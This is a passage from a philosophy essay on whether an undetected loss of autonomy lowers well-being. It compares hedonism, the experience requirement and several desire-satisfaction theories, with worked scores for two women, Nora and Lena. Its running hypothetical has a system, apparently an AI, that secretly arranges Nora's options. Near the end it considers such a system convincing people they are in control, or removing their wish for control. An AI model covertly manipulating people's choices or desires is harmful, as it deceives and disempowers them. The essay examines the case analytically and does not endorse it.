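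First, the goods we think Q lacks are normally enjoyable. People who govern their own lives, for instance, enjoy contemplating their independence. Second, people often get more pleasure by pursuing such goods for their own sake than by aiming at pleasure directly, so it is useful to value them as if they mattered in themselves. Finally, Crisp suggests how we may have come to value them this way. Hunter-gatherers who achieved more probably received a larger share of goods and more esteem from the group, and children learned their values from the attitudes of people around them. On this account, we value running our own lives because doing so has usually been good for us, for example by protecting us from people who would arrange our lives for their own benefit. Nora's case is unusual because she gets the pleasure of independence, including the satisfaction of believing that she is independent,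 without being independent.

The obvious reply is that the same kind of explanation applies to pleasure. Animals that enjoyed food and hated injury were more likely to survive, so evolution would have made us value pleasure and fear pain whether or not they matter in themselves. If an origin in usefulness discredits the value we place on autonomy, it should also discredit the value we place on pleasure, which is the only thing hedonists consider good in itself.

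Crisp anticipates this and answers that the value of pleasure seems less dependent on other people's opinions, and that all human beings have always sought pleasure and avoided pain, whereas some cultures have placed little value on individuality. But we would expect universal agreement if natural selection had produced the attitude, so the agreement does little to show that the attitude is correct. Hedonists do better to argue, as Bramble does, that we can tell pleasure is good from what it is like to feel it. This argument has some force, especially for severe pain, whose badness is hard to doubt while one is suffering it. It is harder for Bramble to use than for others, though, because he defends his theory of pleasure by stressing how badly we understand our own experience. Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open whether anything besides pleasure is good.

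Crisp has another argument for that further claim. He imagines R, who achieves everything P does and lives just as autonomously but takes no pleasure in any of it, and he doubts that her life has any value for her. If he is right, autonomy may be worthless to someone who never enjoys anything, but it could still add value to a life that is already enjoyable, and Lena's life is as enjoyable as Nora's. A hybrid theorist could therefore agree with Crisp about R and still rank Lena above Nora. To rule that out, a hedonist needs an independent argument for the experience requirement, and Bramble offers one that starts from the claim that nothing can harm the dead.

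## Can something you never notice make you worse off?

Hedonists accept that something can harm a person without her noticing it. In an example from the philosopher James Griffin, a cheat deprives someone of an inheritance she didn't know was coming. She feels no loss, but if the money would have paid for an easier old age, her life contains less pleasure than it would have with the inheritance.

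The dispute is about losses that make no difference to experience. Suppose the heir would have left the money in an account and never looked at it. Her life would have felt the same with or without the theft, so a hedonist must conclude that the theft did not make her worse off. Any loss Nora suffers compared with Lena would also make no difference to her experience, so the experience requirement implies that Nora is no worse off. A hedonist who relies on this requirement needs a reason for it that doesn't assume hedonism.

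### Two versions of the requirement

Philosophers use "experience requirement" for two claims. The stronger claim is that no two beings with experiences can differ in well-being unless their experiences feel different. On this claim, if a pig and a human could take exactly the same delight in lying in mud, they would be equally well off while it lasted. That level of well-being might still make a good life for a pig but a poor one for a human, who could usually do better.

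The weaker claim is that something is good for a person only if it enters their experience. This allows that a son's happiness could be good in itself for his father, but only while the father is aware of it. If the son is secretly miserable but writes cheerful letters home, the father's experiences could be the same as if his son were happy. But the son has no happiness for his father to be aware of, so the father lacks a good he would otherwise have had. He is worse off even though nothing feels different to him, which is impossible on the stronger claim.

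L. W. Sumner's theory of well-being shows how easily the two claims get confused. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins 2016) explains that Sumner describes his theory as including an experience requirement because he thinks nobody's life goes well unless they are happy. But he also thinks that a happy person is worse off than she believes if her happiness depends on false information or on values that aren't authentically hers. On his theory, people can overestimate their well-being but can't underestimate it. Facts that never enter a person's experience can therefore lower her well-being, which the stronger claim rules out.

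Only the stronger claim guarantees that Nora and Lena are equally well off, because it implies that two lives that feel the same are equally good for the people living them, whatever else is true of them. The weaker claim allows a difference. Suppose that running one's own life is good for a person as long as she experiences herself doing it. Lena gets this benefit. Nora doesn't, because she isn't running her life, even though her experience feels the same as Lena's. The weaker claim doesn't imply that running one's own life is good for a person, but a hedonist can't use it to rule that out. From here on, "the experience requirement" means the stronger claim.

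### Must a benefit change the person?

Kagan (1992), in *The Limits of Well-Being*, argued that facts about a person's well-being must be facts about the person herself. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. An increase in someone's well-being is a benefit to her.
2. A benefit must change the person herself, and not only her relations to other things.
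3. A person is nothing more than a body and a mind.
4. Therefore, an increase in someone's well-being must involve a change in her body or her mind.

The same reasoning applies to harms. The second premise excludes changes that are purely relational. For example, a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby on the other side of the world, but nothing in her body or mind changes until she hears the news. The difference between Nora and Lena is also relational, since it lies in what was behind the options they came across. If the two women are alike in body and mind, Kagan's argument implies that they are equally well off.

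Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish the experience requirement, because bodies count as well as minds. Suppose someone has a disease without symptoms and dies in an accident before the disease can affect how she feels. Her body differs from a healthy person's, so Kagan's conclusion allows that she was worse off. The essay originally hid this by misprinting one premise as "A person simply is a collection of mental states", which the journal corrected in an *Erratum* to "A person simply is a body and a mind." Even the misprinted premise would have been too weak to establish the requirement, since people have many beliefs and wishes that they aren't feeling at a given moment.

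The second premise is also hard to defend. Kagan found it overwhelmingly plausible but admitted that he had no argument for it. *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009), a blog post about a similar line of reasoning, distinguishes whether an event alters a person's intrinsic properties from whether she has self-interested reasons to care about it. A person might care, for her own sake, whether her husband loves her or only pretends to, even if she could never tell the difference. She may be wrong to care, but the fact that his feelings are not part of her body or mind doesn't show that she is.

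Hawkins suggests that the premise seems plausible because of the cases people usually have in mind. It sounds odd to say that you benefit a woman by fulfilling her wish if she will never find out. But the premise rules out benefits from any relation between a person and the world, including knowledge of her own life, and it sounds much less odd to say that this knowledge benefits her. Someone who already doubts the experience requirement therefore has little reason to accept the premise.

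### Harm after death

Bramble reports feeling that something can't "touch" a person in the way harm requires unless it affects her experiences. He knows that others don't share this feeling, so he offers them an argument:

1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so after her death.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm a person after her death.
3. Therefore, nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences.

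Bramble defends the second premise by citing artists such as Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who were lonely and ill and despaired because almost nobody appreciated their work. Both became famous after they died. Bramble argues that if this success had been good for them, their lives would have turned out not to be so unfortunate after all. But their lives still seem unfortunate, and part of the tragedy is that recognition came too late.

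Bramble concedes that this isn't decisive, because posthumous success might be good for people but only ever slightly. He can't think of a principled reason why the benefit would always be slight, but a desire theorist can offer one. On many desire theories, a satisfied wish benefits a person in proportion to its strength, and there is a limit to how strongly people can want anything. Suppose everything else in Van Gogh's life comes to −100 on a desire theorist's scale, and his wish for recognition had a strength of 10. Fulfilling the wish after his death would raise his total to −90. He would be better off than if the world had forgotten him, but his life would still be a tragedy.

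Others can accept that the dead are beyond harm and reject the first premise instead. Bramble asks why it should matter whether a person is alive if harm doesn't have to affect her experiences. He answers that death puts us beyond harm because it permanently ends experience. But some goods need a living person for a different reason. A friendship can't continue after one of the friends dies, because each of them is an essential part of it. Likewise, nobody can govern, or fail to govern, a life that is over. An objective-list theorist can therefore say that the steering makes Nora's life worse only while she is alive. A desire theorist can reach a similar result by counting a wish's success or failure only if the person still has the wish at the time. In version one, Nora still wants to run her own life while the system is steering her, so her wish counts.

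### Why rocks have no well-being

Willem van der Deijl defends the requirement with an argument that another philosopher, Eden Lin, arrived at independently but rejects. They call a being sentient if it can have experiences.

1. Only sentient beings have well-being.
2. Unless well-being depends entirely on how experiences feel, there is no plausible explanation of why only sentient beings have it.
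3. Therefore, well-being depends entirely on how experiences feel.

The first premise is widely held. Mogensen, in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, attributes a version of it to Peter Singer, who thinks that a life can go better or worse only for a being that can feel pleasure or pain. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* supports a similar idea with a thought experiment in which you are about to become a zombie, a body that will have years of riches and accomplishment but no experiences. A devil threatens to destroy the zombie after a week or two and replace it with a perfect replica. The paper predicts that this threat won't trouble you, because nothing that happens to the zombie matters to you any more.

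Veit's *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* quotes Lin on the challenge that the second premise poses to critics of the requirement. If one sentient being can be better off than another that feels exactly the same, why can't one non-sentient being be better off than another? It would be ad hoc to let well-being vary independently of experience and then simply exclude rocks.

Lin replies that the right kind of theory can explain why rocks have no well-being. A person must enter a race to win it, but winning depends on more than entering. Similarly, sentience may be necessary for having any well-being without determining how much a person has. Some desire theorists think that the desires that matter for well-being are those in which a person feels drawn to something. A rock can't feel drawn to anything, so it has no such desires. Nora can feel drawn to things, and once she wants to run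 her own life, whether she gets what she wants depends on facts outside her experience. For many years, Singer himself held both that only sentient beings have well-being and that well-being consists in satisfied desires.

This reply is harder for some objective-list theorists to use. Trees can be healthy, so a theorist who lists health as good in itself has to explain why health isn't good for trees. A theorist whose list includes only things that require sentience, such as friendship, which involves affection, doesn't face this problem.

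Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), whom Veit also quotes, reverse the argument in the debate about whether AI systems could have well-being. They start from the idea that well-being can change without any change in experience, then ask why a being would need consciousness to have well-being at all. Anyone who finds the second premise convincing must either accept the experience requirement or give up the claim that only sentient beings have well-being. Lin's reply avoids both options.

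### The betrayed man and the deceived businessman

The usual objection to the requirement is that it wrongly implies that people who are happily deceived are no worse off for it. Thomas Nagel's example is a man whose friends betray him and mock him in private, but are always polite to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it. Nagel thinks this is still a misfortune for him. He argues that people are unhappy when they discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed. A hedonist must say instead that betrayal is bad for us only because it leads to unhappiness and other bad experiences.

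That does seem to get things backwards, but a hedonist can reply that discovering a betrayal hurts because people value sincere friendship, and people can strongly value something even if it isn't good for them in itself. Crisp's account of why we value our independence works in the same way. So Nagel's point about unhappiness shows that people care about more than their own experience, but it leaves open whether the other things they care about make their lives go better.

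Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is a more direct test, because it involves comparing two lives. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers 2017) retells the case with two successful men who have identical experiences. Both die believing that they had a loving wife, adoring children, a thriving business and the respect of their community. One of them was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had stolen so much that the firm was about to go bankrupt. Most philosophers who discuss the case expect people to judge that the deceived man had the worse life. If that judgement is correct, the experience requirement is false.

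### Do these judgements track harm?

Weijers thinks the case gives us no reason to believe that deception is bad for people in itself, because irrelevant things also push us towards that answer. The deceived man's family and partner wrong him. He may look like a fool for not noticing. In real life he would probably find out, or at least notice that his wife's hugs lacked tenderness. The case stipulates that none of this affected his experience, but Weijers argues that our gut reactions don't follow such stipulations. We know only about the betrayals in our own lives that came to light, and most of those turned out badly.

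To check whether our judgment depends on disapproval of a deceiver, we can consider a case without one. Suppose a chemist dies believing that she has discovered an effective drug. The drug is useless, and she thinks it works only because of an honest mistake in labelling the samples. Another chemist has exactly the same experiences, but her drug works. If the first chemist's life still seems to have gone less well than the second's, disapproval of a deceiver can't be the reason. It is harder to rule out the influence of expecting her to find out, since we may still imagine how she would have felt, but her death at least makes it clear that she was never disappointed.

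Weijers has another objection, which he calls the freebie problem. Because the businessmen's experiences are equally good, anyone who chooses the undeceived life gets honest relationships without giving anything up. Suppose Anna is 95% sure that only experience matters, but gives a 5% chance to a theory on which not being deceived is worth as much as 10 units of pleasure. For her, the undeceived life has an expected advantage of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, so she should choose it even though she thinks the two lives are probably equally good. The comparison between Nora and Lena has the same flaw, because each has a balance of 80 and someone who chooses Lena's life over Nora's gives up nothing.

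The freebie problem is less serious if we ask which life is better for the person living it, rather than which we would choose. Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, recommends appealing directly to such judgements about lives with identical experiences. Anna can then answer that the lives are probably equal, even if she would choose Lena's out of caution. People may confuse the two questions, so it also helps to give the deceived person some extra happiness, as Weijers suggests. If the steering had raised Nora's balance to 85, Anna's expected advantage of 0.5 would be too small to make her choose Lena's life, so caution alone would not explain why someone still judged Lena's life better.

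Weijers offers a case of his own that includes such a trade-off. Jenny and her husband Fred are atheists who love discussing their shared views about religion. Fred secretly becomes religious but keeps up the conversations because Jenny enjoys them. His new faith also makes him a more attentive husband. They die together in an accident, and she never learns the truth. Weijers asks us to compare her with a second Jenny, whose husband never converts or deceives her, but who is less happy and has a worse marriage.

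The first Jenny seems to have the better life, and Weijers uses the contrast with the businessman to cast doubt on the usual verdict. But the two cases differ in many ways. Fred means well, he deceives Jenny about one subject instead of nearly everything, and the deception improves their marriage. An objective-list theorist who counts deception as a bad could still prefer the first Jenny's life, because her happiness and better marriage outweigh the deception. The case suggests that some deceptions do the deceived person little harm, but it doesn't show that they do her none, which is what a defender of the experience requirement needs.

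### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism, but it is a poor guide to Nora's case. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the machine for life. Hawkins points out that they might refuse for reasons unrelated to their own well-being, such as curiosity about what will happen to the people they love, doubts about the machine or a bias towards the life they already have. She prefers a comparison like Crisp's between P and Q, in which nobody has to choose. Lin thinks such comparisons give us some reason to reject hedonism but don't decisively refute it. But even if Q, who spends her life attached to a machine, is much worse off than P, it doesn't follow that Nora is much worse off than Lena. Q has no friends and does none of the things she thinks she is doing, whereas Nora acts in the real world among real people. Nora lacks control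 over the course of her life and doesn't know that something else is directing it, but a critic of hedonism still has to show that this control and knowledge matter to her well-being.

### Which theories need the requirement

Felt-quality hedonists must accept the experience requirement because it follows from their theory, but someone can accept it without being a hedonist. They could hold that well-being depends only on conscious experience and still value experiences other than pleasure, such as clear thinking. Nora and Lena would be equally well off on any such theory.

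Attitude-based hedonists can reach the same verdict about Nora without the requirement. Standard desire theorists reject the requirement because a desire can go unfulfilled without changing the person's experience, although some add a separate condition that people must be aware of their satisfied desires. Objective-list theorists reject it if their list includes knowledge or real friendship. A hybrid theorist such as Sumner, who lets false information lower the value of a person's happiness, also rejects it.

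The arguments for the requirement are too weak to persuade someone who doesn't already find it plausible. Kagan's premises wouldn't establish it even if they were true, and Bramble's and van der Deijl's arguments each rely on there being only one explanation for something that critics can explain in other ways. The cases of deception count against the requirement to some extent. Weijers shows that they are less clear-cut than philosophers usually assume, but his objections don't explain why the chemist with the useless drug seems worse off. On balance, there is moderate reason to think that the requirement is false and that something Nora never notices could make her life worse.

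Rejecting the requirement leaves open what that something would be. Hawkins argues that the standard cases fail to separate two possible losses: deceived people's lives are not as they want them to be, and they are ignorant of important facts about themselves. Both are true of Nora in version one. The two explanations would have different implications if someone told her the truth late in life. If ignorance makes her worse off, learning about the steering would at least stop the loss from growing. If the loss is that she doesn't run her own life, it would continue for as long as the steering did, whether or not she knew.

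## Does a frustrated wish to run your own life count if you never learn of it?

In version one of the case, Nora wants to run her own life for its own sake, and she dies falsely believing that she did. On the simplest desire-satisfaction theory, her life went worse for her, because a desire is satisfied only if the desired thing happens, whatever the person believes. Many desire theorists think this theory counts too many desires, however, and some of the restrictions they propose would also exclude Nora's.

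### The simple theory

Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends a version with three parts. It is good for you to want something that is the case, and bad for you to want something that isn't. The size of the benefit or harm equals the intensity of the desire. The value of a life for the person living it is the sum of these benefits and harms:

well-being = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires

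The theory is "actualist", meaning it counts the desires people actually have, not the ones they would have if they were better informed. Most desire theorists add that only intrinsic desires count, meaning desires for things for their own sake. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) gives the example of someone who wants to turn on a CD player only because he wants to hear a band. If the player comes on but no music follows, he is no better off.

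Suppose Nora and Lena each want good work, good friends and other things for their own sake, and get them all. Let the intensities of these desires total 20 for each woman, and let her wish to run her own life have an intensity of 6 on the same scale. (This replaces the earlier figure of 10. Only the size of the wish relative to the other desires matters.) Lena's wish is fulfilled, so her score is 20 + 6 = 26. Nora's is frustrated, so her score is 20 − 6 = 14. The gap is 12, twice the intensity of the wish, because Nora misses a benefit of 6 and also suffers a harm of 6.

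Lukas supports the theory with a case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Judy spends thirty years building an institution to advance her ideals. A month before she dies, it collapses and she is publicly disgraced, but her friends hide this from her. The collapse plausibly made her life worse for her, and the simple theory explains why, since she wanted her work to succeed and it failed.

Lukas also responds to Kagan's argument that nothing can benefit a person without changing her body or mind by distinguishing a person from her life. Living in St. Louis is not a feature of Lukas's body or mind, but a biographer who omitted it would leave out part of his life. In his view, whether someone gets what she wants is part of her life in the same way.

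### The stranger on the train

The standard objection to the simple theory is Parfit's case of a traveller who hopes that a sick stranger will recover but never hears of him again. On the simple theory, if the hope has an intensity of 5, the stranger's recovery adds 5 to the traveller's well-being, and his death would subtract 5. In Kagan's even odder example, someone hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime, and the simple theory implies that she is better off if it is.

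There are two natural explanations of why the recovery does nothing for the traveller, and they have opposite implications for Nora. One is that the recovery isn't part of his life. This gives no reason to deny Nora's loss, since it is hard to think of anything more central to her life than who directs it. The other is that he never learns of the recovery. Nora never learns of the steering either, so this explanation would support denying her loss.

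Lukas needs neither explanation because he accepts that the recovery benefits the traveller. Most people have few such desires, he argues, and the ones they have are weak, so we mistake a tiny benefit for none. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, thinks this is on the right track but not enough. A traveller could strongly hope that every stranger he meets does well. If they all do, Lukas has to say that this traveller benefits a great deal, even though the traveller never hears from any of them.

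### Counting only desires about one's own life

Parfit proposed counting only desires about one's own life, though he admitted that it may be unclear what this excludes. Mark Overvold suggested a more exact test: a desire counts only if what the person wants can't be the case at a time when she doesn't exist. The traveller's hope doesn't count, because the stranger can recover after the traveller has died. Nora can't run her own life without existing, so her wish still counts and the scores stay at 26 and 14.

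Overvold's test seems to exclude too much. In the handbook chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood points out that some people want their team to win as much as they want anything for themselves. The test excludes this desire because the team can win without them, but it is hard to believe that they don't benefit from the win.

The test may also exclude too little. Lukas imagines that the traveller wants to *live in a world where* the stranger recovers. This desire passes the test, because the traveller can't live in any world without existing, but it is no more relevant to how his life goes than the original one. James Griffin would instead count only a person's central ends, such as wanting their children to prosper. Lukas replies that it is hard to say what makes an end central. Intense desire isn't enough, since he intensely wants the earth to stay in its orbit, and that isn't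 one of his ends at all.

These problems concern borderline cases, and a wish to run one's own life is clearly about one's own life. Paul Forrester raises a more serious challenge in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, where he argues that the restriction gives the wrong explanation of the stranger case. He describes an author in a repressive country who wants above all to have his book published and read. A friend smuggles the manuscript abroad, where it is published and admired, but the author never learns of this. His desire is about his own life, yet Forrester thinks he benefits no more from its fulfilment than the traveller does from his. If so, the explanation in both cases is that the person never finds out.

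Forrester may be wrong about the author. Imagine a second author whose friend lost the manuscript at the border, and who also hears nothing. If success abroad didn't benefit the first author, the two authors' lives went equally well, which many people will doubt. Far fewer will have the same doubt about the traveller, which is some evidence that the two cases differ.

### Believing that you have what you want

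Heathwood's own repair, Subjective Desire Satisfactionism, is more radical. On this view, a person who wants something benefits whenever she believes at the time that she has it, and is harmed whenever she believes that she doesn't. The arithmetic is the same as before, with beliefs in place of facts. The traveller never comes to believe that the stranger has recovered, so he gets no benefit. Nora believes that she runs her own life, so she gets the full 6, and she and Lena both score 26.

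Hedonists reach the same verdict, and Heathwood thinks this is no coincidence. In his view, being pleased that something is so is the same thing as wanting it for its own sake and believing that it is so. His desire theory is therefore also a form of hedonism.

He replies to cases of deception that a deceived life may be high in well-being but low in dignity, virtue or achievement, and that we confuse ranking lives by well-being with ranking them by these other qualities. That might explain why an onlooker would think less of Nora's life. But Nora herself wanted to run her life, not merely to believe that she did, and it is strange for a theory based on her desires to count the belief as a complete success.

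On the subjective theory, believing that a wish has come true is enough. Forrester argues that a woman who longs to reconcile with her brother would then do just as well to convince herself that they had reconciled, and that she should choose whichever is easier. He calls the result "ersatz well-being". By the same reasoning, an AI system looking after Nora could either let her run her own life or convince her that she does, since both would give her the same 6 units.

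### Being aware that you have it

Forrester's proposal keeps the requirement that a person must get what she wants to benefit, and adds that she must be aware of getting it while she still wants it. By awareness he means conscious knowledge, so a false belief is not enough, and neither is a belief that is true by luck. Suppose you want a friend to get a promotion, and she gets it without telling you. You then fall out so badly that you no longer care, and years later you hear the news. Forrester thinks you never benefit, because by the time you learned of the promotion, you no longer wanted it.

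Heathwood argues for the requirement with a case that mirrors Nora's. A man has everything he wants, but misleading evidence has convinced him that he has none of it, and he is miserable every day. The simple theory seems to imply that he is perfectly well off. A defender of the theory can answer that the case is impossible, since a miserable man presumably wants not to be miserable, and Heathwood himself holds that nobody can be miserable without frustrated desires. But if the man were calm and resigned instead, it would still be odd to say that his life could hardly be going better for him.

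The awareness theory gives Lena 26, the same as the simple theory, assuming for now that she is aware of running her own life. Nora can't be aware of running hers because she isn't running it, so she misses the benefit of 6 and is left with 20. Forrester's requirement is about benefits and leaves open what it takes to harm someone, so it doesn't determine whether we should subtract another 6.

### Does harm require awareness too?

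An account of what is good for people doesn't tell us what is bad for them. *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (Heathwood 2022) uses knowledge as an example. If knowledge is good for us, the matching bad could be ignorance, false belief or unjustified belief. Ignorance is a poor candidate because there are infinitely many truths that nobody will ever know, so everyone's life might be infinitely bad. Similarly, if the good is a desire that the person knows is satisfied, the matching bad could be a desire that the person knows is frustrated, or it could be any frustrated desire. Nora scores 20 if only the frustrations she knows about count, and 14 if they all do.

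Some philosophers doubt that frustration is bad in itself. Kagan suggests that when you want something and don't get it, you only miss an improvement, just as you would if you had never wanted it. On that view, Nora has only missed a benefit. Heathwood replies that on a cloudy day, someone who wants sunshine seems worse off than someone who doesn't care about the weather. The indifferent person has neither gained nor lost anything, so the one who wants sunshine must have lost something. By the same reasoning, Nora's frustrated wish makes her worse off than a steered woman who never cared who ran her life, even though both missed the same benefit.

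Kelley raises a different objection in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, arguing that something is bad for you only if you have a negative attitude towards it, just as a desire theorist thinks that something is good for you only if you have a positive one. On this view, getting something you are averse to is bad for you, but merely not getting what you want isn't. Heathwood tentatively agrees, though he finds the question close. He imagines a train passenger who hears a rumour of free beer and would love one, but won't mind at all if the rumour is false. He asks whether something bad happens to her when no beer comes, or whether she only misses something good.

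People can want to run their own lives in either way, and Nora's score depends on which way she wants it. If she likes the idea as the passenger likes the idea of beer, she only misses a benefit, and her score is 20. If she is also averse to someone else running her life, with an intensity of 6, her score is 14. Counting the frustrated desire and the aversion as separate harms would give 20 − 6 − 6 = 8, but Heathwood thinks this counts the same misfortune twice.

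None of these views makes awareness a condition of harm. Kelley requires a negative attitude towards the thing itself, and Nora can hate the idea of being steered without knowing that it is happening. The case is less clear if she has never thought about being steered. Heathwood separates two meanings of "desire" and "aversion". In the behavioural sense, being averse to something means being disposed to act to stop it, so wanting to run your life is the same as being averse to not running it. In the sense he thinks matters for well-being, it means finding the thing genuinely unappealing. A woman who has never imagined a system choosing her friends may not yet find that unappealing, unless it is enough that she would if she thought of it.

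The stranger case suggests that anyone who thinks people must know about something to benefit from it should also think they must know about it to be harmed by it. If the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit the traveller when he never learns of it, it would be odd for the stranger's death to make the traveller worse off when he never learns of that either.

Yu describes two cases that suggest the opposite. Two businessmen want their families and colleagues to love and respect them, and both have suspended judgment about whether they do. Only the first man is loved and respected, and his life seems better. But if both benefit and harm require a person to have a belief about whether his desire is satisfied, the two men are equally well off. Yu concludes that desire theorists should give up awareness requirements. This doesn't follow, because a theory that requires awareness only for benefit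 can still rank the first man's life higher, since the second man is harmed and the first is neither benefited nor harmed.

That theory still has to explain why the stranger's death doesn't harm the traveller. It could count unnoticed harms only when they concern the person's own life, but then it needs the unclear boundary that the awareness requirement was supposed to replace. Yu's businessmen are still the closer parallel to Nora, because what they want is central to their lives. On an awareness theory, a score of 14 for Nora is better supported than a score of 20, though not strongly.

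### Is Lena aware that no one steers her?

We have assumed that Lena is aware of running her own life. Her belief that she does is true, but she has exactly the same evidence as Nora, whose belief is false. Whether Lena's belief counts as knowledge depends partly on how easily she could have been wrong.

If no steering system exists where she lives, she could not easily have been wrong about running her own life, so by most ordinary standards she knows that she does. We don't usually say that people lack knowledge just because an elaborate deception would have fooled them. But suppose she lives in Nora's country and the system skipped her because of a clerical error. Then her belief is true by luck, so she isn't aware, in Forrester's sense, of running her own life. She therefore gets no benefit from running it, and her score falls to 20. If unnoticed frustration is harmless, she is no better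 off than Nora.

So Lena can lose 6 units because the system steers her neighbours, even though it never does anything to her. It is hard to believe that she loses all the benefit of running her own life when she is still running it, though someone who values her independence may lose something when it comes to depend on luck.

Requiring the awareness to be conscious raises another problem, because Lena rarely thinks about the fact that nobody has secretly chosen her options. If she benefits only while thinking about it, she may benefit very little. If background confidence is enough, she benefits most of the time, but the requirement is then much less demanding than it first appeared.

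### The wish to know

Yu tries to defend the simple theory without restricting it. He argues that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have it, and that descriptions of cases tend to leave out this second desire. If you want your mother to be happy, you are probably also disposed to find out whether she is and to worry when you can't. He thinks these dispositions are enough to count as a desire to know, even if you never put it into words.

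In the stranger case, suppose the traveller's hope that the stranger recovers has an intensity of 5, and his wish to know whether this happens has an intensity of 3. If the stranger recovers but the traveller never hears of it, the traveller gains 5 and loses 3, a net gain of 2. If he had heard the news, he would have gained 8. Yu suggests that we mistake the small gain for no gain.

For Nora, the wish to know has the opposite effect. The traveller gets what he hoped for but doesn't know it, while Nora neither runs her own life nor knows whether she does. Suppose that she and Lena each want, with an intensity of 3, to know whether they run their own lives. If we grant that Lena knows, her score on the simple theory is 20 + 6 + 3 = 29. Nora's is 20 − 6 − 3 = 11, because her belief that she runs her own life is false and so isn't knowledge. The wish to know therefore widens the gap between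 them from 12 to 18.

This approach also gives a more believable result for the Lena who escaped steering by luck. She still gets the 6 for running her own life and loses only the 3 for not knowing it, so she ends up with 23.

The first of Forrester's two main objections imagines two copies of Parfit in different universes, each of whom hopes that the number of atoms is prime. It is prime in only one universe, and neither man ever finds out. With Yu's figures, the man whose hope is fulfilled has a net score of 5 − 3 = 2, and the other has −5 − 3 = −8. The frustrated wish to know lowers both scores by 3, so they still differ by 10, and Forrester thinks they should not differ at all. Yu concedes that his explanation is weak when someone cares much more about the outcome than about knowing it.

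The second objection is a dilemma. If every desire comes with a wish to know whether it is satisfied, that wish comes with another, and so on without end. If only some desires do, some creatures could have desires without any such wish. For example, a dog may want its owner to be home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't wish to know, but it still doesn't seem to benefit until the owner comes out.

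Yu claims only that desires usually come with a wish to know, so his view avoids the regress, but the dog case is a real problem for it. That case doesn't help us with Nora, though, because she understands what it is to be wrong about her own life. Parfit's example about a prime number of atoms doesn't help much either, because someone can deny that the number of atoms affects Parfit's well-being and still think that who runs Nora's life affects hers.

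The scores so far are as follows, assuming that Lena knows she runs her own life.

| Theory | Lena | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Simple theory, or only desires about one's own life | 26 | 14 |
| Subjective theory | 26 | 26 |
| Awareness required for benefit, unnoticed frustration harmless | 26 | 20 |
| Awareness required for benefit, unnoticed frustration harmful | 26 | 14 |
| Simple theory with the wish to know | 29 | 11 |

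### Do people want to run their own lives for its own sake?

All of these figures are based on treating the wish to run one's own life as intrinsic. If Nora wants to run her life only because she expects to choose better than anyone else would, the wish is not counted. If she still gets everything she wants for its own sake, she and Lena both score 20.

It is hard to tell whether people want control for its own sake, because control is usually useful as well. An experiment could try to separate the two motives. For example, a player in a game of chance could choose between making the decisions herself and letting a stranger make them, knowing the odds and the prizes in each case.

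Suppose the gamble she gets by deciding for herself is worth 100 to her, judged only by its odds and prizes. If she cares only about odds and prizes, she should let the stranger decide whenever that gives her a gamble worth more than 100. If she insists on at least 110, the extra 10 is how much she values making the decisions herself.

That result would be some evidence that she wants control for its own sake. It couldn't confirm a figure like 6, because it wouldn't measure how much a wish to run one's whole life weighs against wanting friends or good work. It would also measure desire through choice, and Heathwood thinks this behavioural sense of desire is the wrong one for well-being. And a player who keeps control both decides for herself and prevents anyone else from deciding for her. The experiment wouldn't show which of these she wanted, and a steered person might have one without the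 other.

### What exactly does Nora want?

A wish to run your own life could mean several things, and the steering frustrates only some versions of it. Suppose the system steers Nora only by arranging her options, as it did when it showed her three jobs out of dozens. If she wants to pick whatever she likes best from the options she comes across, her wish is fulfilled, and she and Lena both score 26 on the simple theory. The same is true if she only wants to feel in charge. If she wants nobody to secretly choose her options in order to influence her, her wish is frustrated and she scores 14. If she wants her choices to come from her own reasons, the answer depends on what makes a reason her own.

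Most people probably want both to pick what they like and not to have anyone secretly arrange the choice. Suppose 4 of Nora's 6 units are for the first and 2 are for the second. Her score is then 20 + 4 − 2 = 22, compared with 26 for Lena. On the simple theory, the gap is always twice the intensity of whatever the steering frustrates, so a small change in what Nora wants can greatly change how much she loses.

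A person can also want something under one description and hate it under another. In Forrester's example, Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman but not Clark Kent, unaware that they are the same man. Nora might welcome a service that finds her suitable job openings but be horrified by a system that manipulates her career. If one system does both in the same act, the simple theory has to count one desire as satisfied and another as frustrated.

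The wording of the wish to know matters just as much. Suppose someone tells Nora about the steering at the start and it continues anyway. If she wanted to know *whether* she runs her own life, that wish is now satisfied, and her score rises from 11 to 20 − 6 + 3 = 17, leaving aside any distress. If she wanted to know *that* she runs it, the wish can't be satisfied while the steering continues, and her score stays at 11. Disclosure is therefore worth something to her in itself under the first wording, but under the second only if it helps her end the steering.

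Questionnaires are more useful here than they were for measuring satisfaction, because they can reveal what Nora wants even though they can't reveal that someone is steering her. A researcher could ask whether she would mind if a system had secretly arranged her options to influence her, even if she liked the results. The question wouldn't tell her that this is happening. Since a desire can be a disposition, her reaction is evidence of a wish she may never have put into words.

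On the simple theory, how much people lose by being steered depends on how much they care where their options come from, which varies from person to person. A man who sincerely doesn't care loses nothing when a system arranges his options, while a neighbour who does care may lose a great deal from the same steering.

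## What if the AI shaped the desires it satisfies?

If the harm of steering depends on how much people care about it, a system could reduce the harm by making them care less. In version two of the case, the system has removed Nora's wish to run her own life. She now gets everything she wants, so a desire theorist who found a loss in version one has to say whether she has still lost anything.

### Two ways to satisfy a desire

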